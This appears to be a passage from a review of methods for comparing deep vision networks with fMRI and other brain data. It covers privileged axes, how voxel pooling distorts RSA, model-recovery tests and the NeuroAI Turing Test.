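In the algebra, a network's own units are one of infinitely many possible sets of axes. Some researchers reply that the units are "privileged" because many networks apply ReLU to each unit separately. A face unit and a body unit can both work under ReLU, but a unit for (F − B)/√2 would have to go negative for bodies, which ReLU prevents. Firing rates cannot be negative either. A network with units that cannot go negative is therefore not free to rotate its features.

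To test whether different networks settle on similar units, Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a score that compares units individually:

s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ r(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here r(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the correlation across images between unit i of one system and unit j of the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the matching given to that pair. Every unit in a system gets the same total share. If both systems have the same number of units, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. If one system has units F and B and the other has their rotated versions, (F + B)/√2 and (F − B)/√2, the score is 0.71 when F and B are independent and equally variable, even though a linear fit between the two systems would be perfect.

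Khosla and Williams took pairs of trained image classifiers, gradually rotated one network's activations towards random axes, and recalculated the score. The match declined steadily in both early and late layers, even when the networks had different architectures or training images. Rotation would have made no difference if the axes were arbitrary, so the units of separately trained networks resemble each other more than chance predicts, though they are far from identical.

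The score also distinguished between models on the Natural Scenes Dataset when linear prediction did not. It ranked convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns across an image, above transformers as models of the ventral stream, the pathway most associated with recognising objects. Khosla and Williams note that this fits the usual understanding of these systems. But the true ranking is unknown, so the agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

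Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that representational axes are consistent between individuals, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage.

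*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment on whether the axes affect performance. The researchers trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for avoiding a match. For every layer tested, the networks rewarded for matching classified images more accurately. This supports the idea that some axes are better for the task, but the matching score also depends on what information the layer contains, so networks trained to avoid a match may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

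*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It considers minimal networks, which meet strict conditions that rule out redundant parts. It proves that if two such networks match up to a linear transformation at the final layer, their individual axes must match one layer earlier, and the same reasoning then applies back through the network. This suggests that a hard enough task can greatly restrict the possible solutions. However, trained vision models usually have more units than they need, so it is unclear how well the theorem applies to them.

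These arguments are also harder to apply to fMRI because they concern neurons and model units, while a voxel is a mixture of neurons. A voxel preserves a neural axis only if neurons with the same preference cluster together. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that only about the first ten dimensions of people's responses showed evidence of a shared location in the brain. Most of the shared information appeared only after the researchers rotated each person's responses to match the others'. The researchers note that better anatomical alignment might reveal more dimensions with a shared location.

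Privileged axes are therefore a reason to compare individual units, and they may help with coarse distinctions such as faces versus places. But a linear encoding score still can't support claims about features, because a linear encoding model can make the same predictions after any invertible linear mixing of the units.

### Which neural codes fMRI could detect

fMRI does recover meaningful similarities between images, despite all the averaging. Guest and Love (2017), in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, worked out what this success implies about how the brain represents things.

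Part of the answer follows from fMRI's limited resolution. Neurons with similar preferences must cluster to some extent, and the neural code cannot depend entirely on the precise timing of spikes.

The code must also be what Guest and Love call functionally smooth, meaning that similar inputs produce similar patterns of activity. Functional smoothness differs from spatial smoothness across the cortex. Multiplying an image by a matrix of random weights yields a pattern that looks like noise, but similar images still yield similar patterns, so RSA can detect their similarity.

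A factorial code shows how similarity can disappear even without any measurement noise. Suppose a stimulus has three features, a, b and c, each equal to 1 or −1. The code represents each feature, every combination of them and a constant:

(1, a, b, c, ab, ac, bc, abc)

To compare two stimuli, multiply their codes entry by entry and add the results. The total is

(1 + aa′)(1 + bb′)(1 + cc′)

where a′, b′ and c′ belong to the second stimulus. If the stimuli differ in any feature, one bracket is zero and so is the whole product. Two stimuli that share two features are therefore exactly as dissimilar as two that share none. Guest and Love prove this for factorial codes in general, using the fact that a square matrix with orthogonal columns of equal length also has orthogonal rows.

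If each entry were a separate voxel, RSA would detect no similarity structure in such a region. An encoding model given a, b and c could still predict the three voxels that carry them, so the proof counts more against RSA than against encoding models.

Hash codes, which computers use to index data, also destroy similarity, because a tiny change in the input produces an unrelated output. Guest and Love conclude that the brain cannot rely only on such codes, or fMRI responses to a robin would not look more like responses to a sparrow than responses to a car. They do not rule out that the brain uses hash codes alongside smoother ones.

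Deep networks fall between these extremes. Guest and Love simulated 100 networks with random weights and up to eight layers. The inputs were random patterns and increasingly distorted copies of them. They measured smoothness as the correlation between the similarity of two inputs and the similarity of the activity they produced. This correlation fell from 0.86 after one layer to 0.22 after eight.

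Training did not prevent a similar loss in Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The test used 40 photographs of musical instruments, vehicles, mammals and birds. In a middle layer, the activity for lions was more similar to the activity for robins than to the activity for guitars. In a later layer, photographs of the same kind of animal or object still produced similar activity, but the activity for mopeds was no more similar to that for sports cars than to that for robins. Sparse activity did not explain the loss, because activity was less sparse in the later layer than in the middle one.

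If the highest visual areas work like that later layer, similarities should be harder to find there with fMRI. But Guest and Love compared the activity of network units directly, without averaging it into voxels. Their results show that depth can weaken similarity in a network, but do not measure how much averaging adds to the problem.

Similarity can also be a poor guide to what a system computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, 2025) gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The stored patterns look unrelated to the calculation, but the result is correct. In less extreme cases, networks represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. The published version, *Representation Biases*, reports similar biases in several types of network and warns that they could distort comparisons with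 brains. A model might match a brain region on its strongest features while missing others that matter just as much to what the region does.

### How pooling changes apparent similarity

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen simulated how voxels pool the activity of neurons. They begin with an extreme case in V1, where neurons that respond to horizontal and vertical bars lie close together, while neurons that respond to different parts of the visual field lie further apart. A voxel therefore mixes the two orientations but preserves the location.

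A simplified version has four neurons, one for each combination of left or right position and horizontal or vertical orientation. Two voxels each add up the two neurons for one position. The squared distances between three pairs of images are:

| Images compared | Distance in neurons | Distance in voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Two horizontal bars vs two vertical bars | 4 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar on the left vs vertical bar on the left | 2 | 0 |
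| Horizontal bar on the left vs the same bar plus one on the right | 1 | 1 |

The two images whose neural responses differ most produce identical voxel responses. Across the 28 pairs formed from all eight images that contain one or two such bars, the neuron and voxel distances correlate at −0.21. An accurate model of the neurons would therefore get a negative RSA score, even with noise-free measurements.

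Pooling would do much less damage if each voxel mixed neurons at random. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that enough random mixtures approximately preserve the distances between patterns, and the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. This may explain why RSA on voxels sometimes agrees well with RSA on neurons. But voxels don't mix neurons at random, because they average neighbouring neurons, which often have related preferences.

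To see how much this matters with ordinary pictures, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen used AlexNet in place of a brain. Its first five layers contain maps in which each unit responds to one feature at one place in the image. Each simulated voxel took a bell-shaped average over neighbouring places and mixed the features with random positive weights. The researchers simulated 12 people viewing 92 photographs of objects, with 500 voxels per layer, substantial noise, and an averaging width that varied from person to person.

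Widening or narrowing the average often changed a layer's dissimilarity matrix more than switching to another layer did. A researcher who ignored this averaging could therefore mistake an effect of voxel size for a difference between models.

### Recovering the right layer with a measurement model

A measurement model adds the missing step between a model's activations and the scan. Instead of comparing AlexNet's units directly with voxels, the researcher simulates the voxels that each layer would produce and compares those with the data. The exact averaging width is unknown, so Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen tried 20 values and calculated the probability of each layer m given the measured dissimilarities d:

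p(m | d) ∝ p(m) × (1/20) Σᵢ p(d | m, θᵢ)

Here p(m) is the layer's probability before seeing the data, which was the same for all five layers, and θᵢ is one of the 20 widths. p(d | m, θᵢ) is how likely the observed dissimilarities would be if that layer and width had produced them, allowing for noise.

Suppose there were only three widths, narrow, medium and wide. The likelihoods of the data at these widths are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 under layer A, and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 under layer B. A researcher who assumed narrow averaging would favour B by ten to one. Averaging over the widths gives 0.11 for A and 0.053 for B, so A becomes more probable, at 67%.

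The researchers applied three analyses to the same simulated data. The first, ordinary RSA, ranked the layers by how well their matrices correlated with the data. The other two used the probabilistic RSA calculation above, one with the measurement model and one without it.

| Analysis of the 12 simulated people together | True layer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RSA, ignoring pooling | 3 of 5 layers |
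| Probabilistic RSA, ignoring pooling | 2 of 5 layers |
| Probabilistic RSA, modelling pooling | 5 of 5 layers |

With the measurement model, probabilistic RSA was also right for 58 of the 60 individual datasets. Without it, the method correctly identified the first and third layers but attributed data from the other three to the third layer, each time with a probability near 1. Ordinary RSA, which is statistically simpler, at least showed signs of a problem, because the true layer fell short of the noise ceiling in four of the five cases.

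This is strong evidence that coarse, noisy voxels can retain enough information to tell similar models apart. But the test was favourable, because the analysis used the same kind of pooling that had generated the data and the true layer was always a candidate. The researchers did not try the method on real fMRI data. A real measurement model also needs assumptions about where each model unit would lie on the cortex. AlexNet's maps provide each unit's position in the visual field, but not which features should be neighbours.

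### How often a wrong layer wins significantly

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, simulated a more realistic scan. They also generated voxels from AlexNet, but added a slow haemodynamic response and noise correlated over time and between neighbouring voxels. As in a real experiment, they estimated the response to each image from the resulting time series. They then compared the voxels' dissimilarity matrix with that of each complete layer.

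A wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 1.5% of cases. This is much better than the two errors in five that Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen found with ordinary RSA, but the studies counted errors differently. A wrong layer that came first by a statistically insignificant margin would count as an error in the earlier study but not in this one. The 1.5% rate therefore does not mean that the method identified the true layer 98.5% of the time.

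Schütt and colleagues also showed that the choice of images can make one model wrongly appear better than another. In a separate simulation, they created two models that performed equally well over 1,000 conditions, such as images, and then used a smaller sample of conditions in each experiment. Tests that allowed for differences between people but not between conditions found a significant difference between the models far too often. With 40 simulated people, the false-positive rate reached 60%, when it should have been 5%. Adding people made the problem worse, because the tests then measured more precisely an advantage that existed only for the sampled conditions.

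The solution is to estimate how much the scores would vary with new people and new images. Researchers often do this by repeatedly resampling both from the data, a method called bootstrapping. But resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. If differences between people contribute a variance of 1, differences between images 2 and noise 1, the true total is 4, but the simple bootstrap gives 6. Schütt and colleagues correct it by combining three estimates:

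corrected variance = 2(V people + V images) − V both

Resampling only people gives a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and resampling only images gives 2 + 1 = 3. The corrected variance is 2(2 + 3) − 6 = 4. With this correction, a wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in 0.3% of simulations. The method estimated uncertainty well with at least 20 people and 40 images. The Natural Scenes Dataset and BOLD Moments have plenty of images but only eight and ten people, respectively.

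### Known networks in place of brain recordings

Researchers more often want to compare whole architectures than layers of one network. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether standard methods could compare architectures. They replaced the brain with one of six known networks and compared it with candidates that included the same architecture, usually trained from different starting weights, and five others. They used 3,000 units from each layer of the network that replaced the brain, and its activations had no noise.

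Ridge regression usually gave the correct architecture the highest median score. But for several layers of three of the networks, a wrong architecture scored higher. In one case, the hidden network was the feedforward ResNet18, but the best match was CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. A researcher who knew only the scores would have inferred the wrong kind of circuit, even though the data were noise-free.

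Centered kernel alignment, a method closely related to RSA that fits no weights, ranked the correct architecture first for the networks tested, although some others scored nearly as high. Using all the hidden network's units separated the correct architecture from the others more clearly. This is encouraging for fMRI, which covers whole regions, although its voxels do not record each unit individually.

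Han and colleagues then removed the exact architecture from the list and tested whether the scores could still distinguish convolutional networks from transformers. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with each of three hidden networks. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. The difference between the groups was not significant for 10 of the hidden networks' layers with ridge regression, and for 15 with centered kernel alignment. A study that tested only one or two models of each type could easily have picked the wrong type.

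AlexNet predicted electrode recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, and sometimes slightly better. This prediction score probably could do little to distinguish a good model from the right one, since the brain is unlikely to resemble AlexNet as closely as another AlexNet does.

Han and colleagues give no single recovery rate, but Avitan and Golan (2025) give one for human similarity judgements in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. Neither study tested recovery with fMRI data.

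### The cost of flexible fitting

Avitan and Golan used a large collection of choices in which people saw three images and picked the odd one out. They began by fitting 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million of these choices. If X holds a network's activations, a fitted matrix W transforms them, and the similarities between images are

S = XWWᵀXᵀ

The probability that image a is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two images are:

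P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

For example, if b and c have a similarity of 2, the other two pairs have a similarity of 1, and T is 1, the model picks a in 58% of cases. Raising T makes the choices more random. The researchers set T separately for each network so that its simulated choices were as variable as people's.

They then used each fitted network to generate a new set of choices in place of the human participants' choices. For all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the choices, they started again from the original activations and fitted a new W. Recovery succeeded if the generating network predicted choices about images held out from the fit better than the other 19 did. They ran 600 such tests for each amount of data.

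| Training choices | True network ranked first |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | less than 20% |
| 100,000 | less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | less than 80% |

Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the predictions contained information about the true network. But even with millions of choices, the best-fitting network was the wrong one in more than a fifth of the tests. When the researchers added ten networks, the share of tests that identified the correct network levelled off near 70%. Identifying only whether the generating network was convolutional or a transformer was no easier, at 70.3% accuracy.

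The errors were also systematic. One network, a version of CLIP trained to match images with captions, often ranked first when another network had generated the data. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on data they had generated. Reducing every network to 500 features did not help, so the larger networks' extra weights were not the main cause.

The fitted transformation was part of the problem because it moved all the networks towards the same pattern of human similarity judgements, which reduced the differences between them. Networks that had to change most to fit human judgements were the hardest to recover. In the extreme case, where two models differ only by an invertible mixing of their features, an unrestricted linear fit can make them identical, and no amount of data is enough to tell which one generated the choices.

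Recovery stayed below 80% even when Avitan and Golan changed the penalty. The new penalty pulled W towards a multiple of the identity matrix instead of pulling all weights towards zero. Such a matrix would leave the original similarities unchanged apart from their scale, so a strong penalty could no longer make a network worse than it was before fitting.

Restricting W to fewer weights made the true network easier to identify, but the networks then predicted real people's choices less accurately. With a full W, several networks came close to the human noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

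### Weighing recovery from voxels against misidentification

The success with simulated voxels and the failures with flexible fitting are compatible. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's measurement model had one unknown quantity, the averaging width. Changing it moved each layer's predictions along a curve, and the curves for different layers did not cross, so no two layers made the same predictions. A full linear transformation of 1,000 features has a million adjustable weights, enough for different models to make nearly the same predictions.

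Standard fMRI encoding models are closer to the flexible case, since they often fit thousands of weights to each voxel. Their high scores, and the near-ties between very different networks on real scans, are what one would expect if the fit hides differences between models. The simulations do not show how often this happens with fMRI, because voxels give many continuous measurements for each image, while an odd-one-out choice gives one of three answers. Avitan and Golan say that their recovery rates cannot be carried over to neural data.

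All the recovery tests also include the true model among the candidates, but no available network is a complete copy of human visual cortex. The network that best matches a real brain may only be the least wrong candidate, or the one whose features are easiest to reweight.

More informative images could help distinguish between models. Han and colleagues found that photographs and realistic objects separated architectures better than textures and noise did, and Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the candidate models disagree. Such images can expose differences that a random set of photographs rarely tests, but they can't separate models that make identical predictions after fitting.

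Before ranking models on a real dataset, a researcher can also run a recovery test. The researcher simulates voxels from each candidate model, adds noise until they are as repeatable as the real voxels, and checks how often the planned analysis picks the model that generated them. If the analysis often confuses two models in this test, a small difference between their scores on the real scans is no reason to prefer either.

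## Comparisons of many models on the same fMRI data

When researchers compare many models on real fMRI scans, networks with different architectures, training tasks and training images often score nearly the same in a given brain region. Similar scores may mean that the networks have learned something in common with the brain, or only that the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

### Early comparisons

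Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared human inferior temporal cortex with nine image classifiers that had 8 to 201 layers. The brain data came from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The researchers applied RSA to trained and untrained versions of each network, with and without fitting. To fit a network, they weighted the principal components of each layer's activations, and then the layers themselves, to match the brain data. They tested the fitted networks on images and people not used for fitting.

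Storrs and colleagues compared nine neural networks on the same fMRI data. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by a further 124%. After training and fitting, all nine networks did equally well. Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' shared features, such as many layers of local filters, matter more than their differences.

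The large gain from fitting also suggests another explanation for the tie. The networks may have learned similar features in different proportions, and fitting would then have removed that difference.

Different networks can also fail to match the same brain areas. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with scans from three experiments, using RSA without any fitting. It counted a region as "fully captured" if a network matched it as well as people's brains matched one another. In the first experiment, three networks met this standard in V1 to V3 for pictures of real objects, but none did in the higher object areas. For artificial objects, every network fell short in the early areas, and all but one did in the higher areas. A recurrent network and one trained on stylised images had similar problems.

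The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. The first experiment had six participants and eight object categories, which give only 28 pairs to compare. "Fully captured" meant that the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

A larger comparison by Conwell and colleagues in 2024 again found that very different architectures can reach similar alignment, as Höfling and colleagues report. The variety of images in a network's training had the most consistent influence on its alignment scores.

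### Forty-seven models on BOLD Moments

Höfling and colleagues tested 47 models on 19 regions of visual cortex. Twenty-six of the models were ResNet-50s trained on the same four million indoor scenes but on different tasks, such as estimating depth or finding edges. The others included ordinary image classifiers, CLIP, several video networks and VGGT, which estimates the three-dimensional structure of a scene. For each model and region, the researchers chose the layer that did best on the training clips, then scored it on the 102 test clips with both RSA and an encoding model.

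V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn by predicting hidden parts of videos, scored highest overall on both measures, but its lead was small and it did not lead everywhere. The table gives the encoding models' R² for five of the networks. LO2 is an object-responsive area on the side of the visual cortex.

| Model | Training task | V1 | V4 | LO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (giant) | predict hidden parts of videos | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
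| CLIP (ResNet-50) | match images with captions | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| VGGT | estimate 3D structure | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | label objects in varied photographs | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | label objects in indoor scenes | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The last two rows show that the comparison detects some differences, since the networks trained on indoor scenes consistently scored below all the others. The comparison ranks the good models less reliably.

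Höfling and colleagues counted a model as "effectively equivalent" to the top model if its mean score fell inside the 95% confidence interval for the top model's mean. They computed the interval by bootstrapping over the ten participants. Most regions had several such models.

This rule is rough, and it can treat two models as equivalent even when one is consistently better. Suppose the top model's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.06 across ten people. The interval then runs from about 0.16 to 0.24. A second model that scores exactly 0.01 lower in every person has a mean of 0.19, so it counts as equivalent. On the other hand, the interval ignores variation between clips, so a different set of clips might reverse the ranking.

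### When a model predicts a brain better than another brain does

Höfling and colleagues also predicted each person's responses from another person's responses in the same region. Encoding models built on the best networks matched or beat these person-to-person predictions in almost every region. In LO1, next to LO2, the ordinary image classifier ConvNeXt-small matched them with an R² of 0.24, and VGGT reached 0.30.

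Part of the networks' advantage over a second brain is that their activations contain no noise. Suppose a voxel's measured responses have a reliability of 0.5. A second brain with identical noise-free responses and the same amount of noise would correlate with those measured responses at 0.5. A model that correlates at 0.75 with the noise-free responses would correlate with the measured ones at 0.75 × √0.5, or about 0.53. Regression on many voxels averages out some of the second brain's noise, which shrinks the model's advantage.

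The researchers therefore calculated another reference by using the average of nine people's data to predict the tenth person's. This reference was substantially higher, and they suggest it may be a more meaningful target.

RSA gave different results on the same scans. The largest V-JEPA 2 model reached 86% of the pairwise reference in V6, a motion-related area, but 57% in V1 and only 30% in the fusiform face complex (FFC). No model reached the reference in any region.

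Ties also mean less when the scores are low. If two models' predictions correlate with a voxel's responses at r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the two sets of predictions can be as low as

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If two models both score 0.9, their predictions must correlate at 0.62 or more. If both score 0.5, which is close to the best results in V4, their predictions can correlate at anything from −0.5 to 1. Two models with the same modest score may therefore make very different predictions.

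### Separating tied models by their cross-region patterns

A good model of V1 should resemble V1 more than it resembles a face area. Höfling and colleagues based a second test on this idea. They compared one person's V1 with every visual region in another person, which gave a list of 19 scores called V1's alignment pattern. They then made the same list for a model layer that matched V1 well, and correlated the two lists.

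Here is a made-up example with four regions, in which both models score 0.5 in V1:

| Compared with | V1 | V2 | V4 | FFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Model A's pattern correlates perfectly with human V1's, and model B's correlates at 0.35. Model B contains something that predicts V1 but matches V4 even better.

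In the real data, each region's pattern was similar from person to person and different from the patterns of other regions. No model matched a person's pattern as well as other people did. The models with the best ordinary scores often matched the patterns poorly, and V-JEPA 2 did badly in most regions. For most regions, few models tied for the best result on both tests.

This shows that fMRI data can distinguish between models that a single-region score cannot. It is less clear that the remaining models work more like the brain. The researchers require both tests because a correlation between patterns ignores how high the scores are, so a model with low scores can still have the right pattern.

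The test also favours brains because blood flow and voxel averaging blur both people's responses but not the model's activations. If this blur makes neighbouring regions look more alike, it could shape the human patterns in a way that no unblurred model would reproduce. Simulating the fMRI measurement on the model's activations before comparing them would show how much of the model's shortfall the blur explains.

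As an independent check, the researchers compared the human patterns with maps of the brain's wiring from 1,065 people. The two agreed better than chance in six of the 19 regions: V1, V2, V3, V3B, V7 and IPS1. This supports the idea that the patterns reflect real relations between areas, mostly for the early visual areas.

### Which parts of the response a model recovers

Nakamura and colleagues looked for differences between tied models within a single region. They used the 515 photographs that all eight Natural Scenes participants saw, and seven areas from V1 to hV4. This gave 112 sets of responses to predict, one for each area in each hemisphere of each participant.

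They began by finding the dimensions of each region's response that repeat from one showing to the next. A dimension here is a pattern of activity across the region's voxels that grows or shrinks from image to image. The researchers randomly divided the showings of each photograph into two groups and averaged each group. They then fitted a regression that predicted one set of averages from the other through a small number of dimensions, and fitted another in the opposite direction. After 20 random divisions they had 40 fits, which they combined as

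T = (1/40) Σ QQᵀ

The columns of each Q are the dimensions that one fit kept. The eigenvectors uⱼ of T are the region's reproducible dimensions. Each has a weight ωⱼ between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently the fits kept it.

Next, the researchers predicted the region's responses from a model, or from another person's brain, and noted which dimensions the predictions spanned. If the columns of Qₛ are those dimensions, the coverage of uⱼ is

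cⱼ = ‖Qₛᵀuⱼ‖²

This is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along uⱼ and 0 if they cannot vary along it at all. A recovery profile lists the weighted average of the coverage for the first dimension, the first two, and so on:

Cₖ = Σ ωⱼcⱼ / Σ ωⱼ, for j = 1 to k

Suppose three dimensions have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. A model that covers them at 1, 1 and 0.5 has a C₃ of 0.95, and a second model that covers them at 1, 0.25 and 0.5 has a C₃ of 0.65. Both cover the leading dimension completely, so if that dimension dominates the responses, the two models could predict them about equally well.

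On average, the first three dimensions held 88.6% of the total weight. They were recovered well from other people's brain data. Average coverage fell from 0.96 for the first dimension to 0.87 for the first ten.

The researchers then compared trained and untrained versions of four networks. In 29 cases, the two versions predicted a region with accuracies within 0.01 of each other, but their profiles differed by an average of 0.149 in favour of the trained version. Among equally accurate pairs of human brains, 90% had profiles that differed by less than 0.035. The difference between the networks exceeded 0.035 in 23 of the 29 cases, and the trained version had the better profile in 21.

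Prediction accuracy differed by more than 0.01 in about 94% of the 448 pairs of trained and untrained networks. The remaining pairs show that a trained and an untrained network can differ greatly despite nearly equal accuracy, but they are too few to show that prediction accuracy usually fails to detect training.

Coverage measures whether a model's predictions can vary along a dimension, not whether they vary correctly, so a model could cover a dimension fully and still predict the wrong value for each image. In a separate check, Nakamura and colleagues found that dimensions with higher coverage also tended to be easier to predict. The researchers do not say what any dimension stands for, because similar fits can rotate the dimensions into one another, so a recovery profile cannot be used to label a model's features.

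### Three dimensions or thousands

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner) found, using data from the same eight people, that image-related variance extends over thousands of dimensions. This is nearly the opposite of what a reader might conclude from the 88.6%, that early visual cortex has only about three reliable dimensions.

The researchers took a person's responses to two separate showings of about 10,000 photographs and used seven-eighths of the photographs to find the dimensions that the two sets of responses shared. They then used the remaining photographs to measure how strongly the two sets varied together along each dimension. This measure would average zero if the responses were only noise.

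The shared variance fell smoothly across nearly four orders of magnitude, roughly in proportion to k^−1.6 for the kth dimension. Comparisons between people could use only 766 photographs that they had all seen, and the pattern held there for about two orders of magnitude. A region at the front of the brain showed a similar decline with a signal about ten times weaker, so the shape of the curve is not specific to vision.

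The two studies measured different things:

| | Recovery profiles | Variance spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Images that define the dimensions | 103 at a time | about 8,750 at a time |
| Responses | denoised betas | betas without that denoising |
| Brain area | one early area in one hemisphere | all visually responsive cortex, and V1 to V4 separately |
| Dimensions per fit | the fewest that predict well, 20 at most | as many as the images and voxels allow |
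| Quantity reported | how consistently fits keep a dimension | how much repeatable variance it has |
| Weak dimensions | mostly dropped | averaged in groups |

The rule for keeping dimensions largely explains the low count. Nakamura and colleagues chose the smallest number of dimensions whose accuracy was within one standard error of the best. The weights add up to the average number of dimensions a fit keeps, and no weight can exceed 1. If the fits keep 3.33 dimensions on average, which was the median across the regions, the top three can have at most 90% of the total weight. The observed 88.6% is close to that limit, which shows that the fits tend to keep the same few dimensions, but it is little evidence of how much signal lies outside them.

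Averaging in groups explains the high count. Suppose there are 1,000 weak dimensions, and the true variance of each is a tenth of the random error in its estimate. A researcher could not detect any of them alone, but averaging all 1,000 reduces the error by a factor of about 32, so their mean variance is more than three times its error. The researcher learns that the group contains signal, but not what any one dimension represents.

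Both results can therefore be right. If variance fell as k^−1.6 over 10,000 dimensions, the first three would hold about 66% of it and the first ten about 82%, leaving about 18% for the other 9,990.

That remainder hardly affects an RSA score. When researchers measure similarity as the dot product of two response patterns, each dimension influences the similarity matrix in proportion to the square of its variance, so the first ten dimensions would account for 99.8% of the matrix. In the scans, the RSA correlation between two people barely changed when the researchers reduced one person's data to its ten leading components.

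Two models that agree on about ten broad dimensions can therefore score equally well on RSA even if they differ on all the finer ones. The scans contain information that could distinguish the models, down to the scale of single voxels, but the usual scores give it almost no weight. Using that information requires thousands of images, more than most fMRI experiments have, though the Natural Scenes Dataset has enough.

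### Outside natural photographs

The choice of images can also produce a tie. For *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026), Gifford, Cichy and colleagues scanned the eight Natural Scenes participants again with 284 new images. Most were artificial, including spiral gratings, coloured noise, single words, and scenes with altered contrast. They fitted encoding models to the original photographs and tested them on both kinds of image.

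Every model did worse on the new images, relative to the noise ceiling. Weak signals don't explain the drop, because the new images accounted for about 36% to 80% of the variance in single-trial responses across visual cortex, compared with 20% to 60% for the original photographs.

The models also differed more on the new images. On ordinary photographs, AlexNet predicted early areas better than a vision transformer did, and the transformer predicted higher areas better. The largest gap anywhere in the visual cortex was 10 percentage points of explainable variance. On the new images, the transformer predicted both early and higher areas better, by up to 25 points.

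Gifford and colleagues found a similar change in two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, one trained on labelled images and the other, MoCo, trained without labels. The largest gap between them rose from 5 points to 10, and MoCo went from leading only in early areas to leading in higher areas as well. The average gaps were smaller.

The same weakness can appear with natural photographs. When the researchers held back for testing a cluster of photographs that had produced unusual brain responses, the models' scores fell between their scores on typical photographs and their scores on synthetic images.

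Using the same scanning sessions for training and test data also raised the usual score. When the researchers took the training and test photographs from different sessions, the average score on ordinary photographs fell by 6.5 percentage points. The score on synthetic images, which always came from a separate session, hardly changed. A benchmark that mixes sessions between training and test data can therefore produce scores that partly reflect the day of the scan.

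Synthetic images such as gratings and noise drive early visual areas strongly but contain little that higher areas respond to, so the new data are more informative about V1 than about object recognition. The data also cannot show which model is right, because a transformer that predicts responses to gratings better than AlexNet does may still compute them differently from the brain.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

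None of these comparisons sets a standard for when a model is good enough to call brain-like. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine's conversation could pass for a person's. The NeuroAI version also requires the machine's internal activity to be as similar to a brain's as one brain's is to another's.

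Let M be any measure of distance between two systems, Xᵢ the responses of brain i and Xₘ the activations of the model. The researcher collects two sets of distances:

- between brains: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different brains
- between model and brains: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every brain

A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of the whole organism must also pass on behaviour, but a model of one brain area can be tested on that area alone.

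The best argument for the proposal to report brain-to-brain scores beside models' scores is that a ranking alone doesn't show how close any model is to the brain. A model can lead a benchmark and still be far from the brain, or trail the leader slightly when both are already as close as another person's brain would be. Feather and colleagues point out that papers often put brain-to-brain scores in a supplement or omit them. By their account, models reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals on some common tests of object vision, but fall well short for hearing and for the frontal brain areas of monkeys that predict how objects will move.

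Researchers can also use the comparison to decide what data to collect. If brains appear more similar to one another as more images are added, the existing dataset was too small to test the models properly. When a model passes, Feather and colleagues recommend testing it with harder images and stricter measures rather than declaring the problem solved.

Noisy data, however, make the test easier to pass, because noise makes brains look less alike and so lowers the standard for the model. Feather and colleagues ask researchers to correct both sets of scores for noise, but the pairwise reference on BOLD Moments did not include this correction. A small sample can also make the test easier to pass. With three animals, there are three distances between brains and three between the model and the brains. A two-sided rank test on two groups of three cannot give a p-value below 0.1, so no model could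 fail that part of the test at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can make the test too lenient, but regard this as a fault of the dataset, not of the test. In practice, the two faults are hard to separate because researchers can only run the test on existing data. Feather and colleagues also note that a model may beat the brain-to-brain score because it resembles an average brain, much as the average of many guesses can be more accurate than a typical guess.

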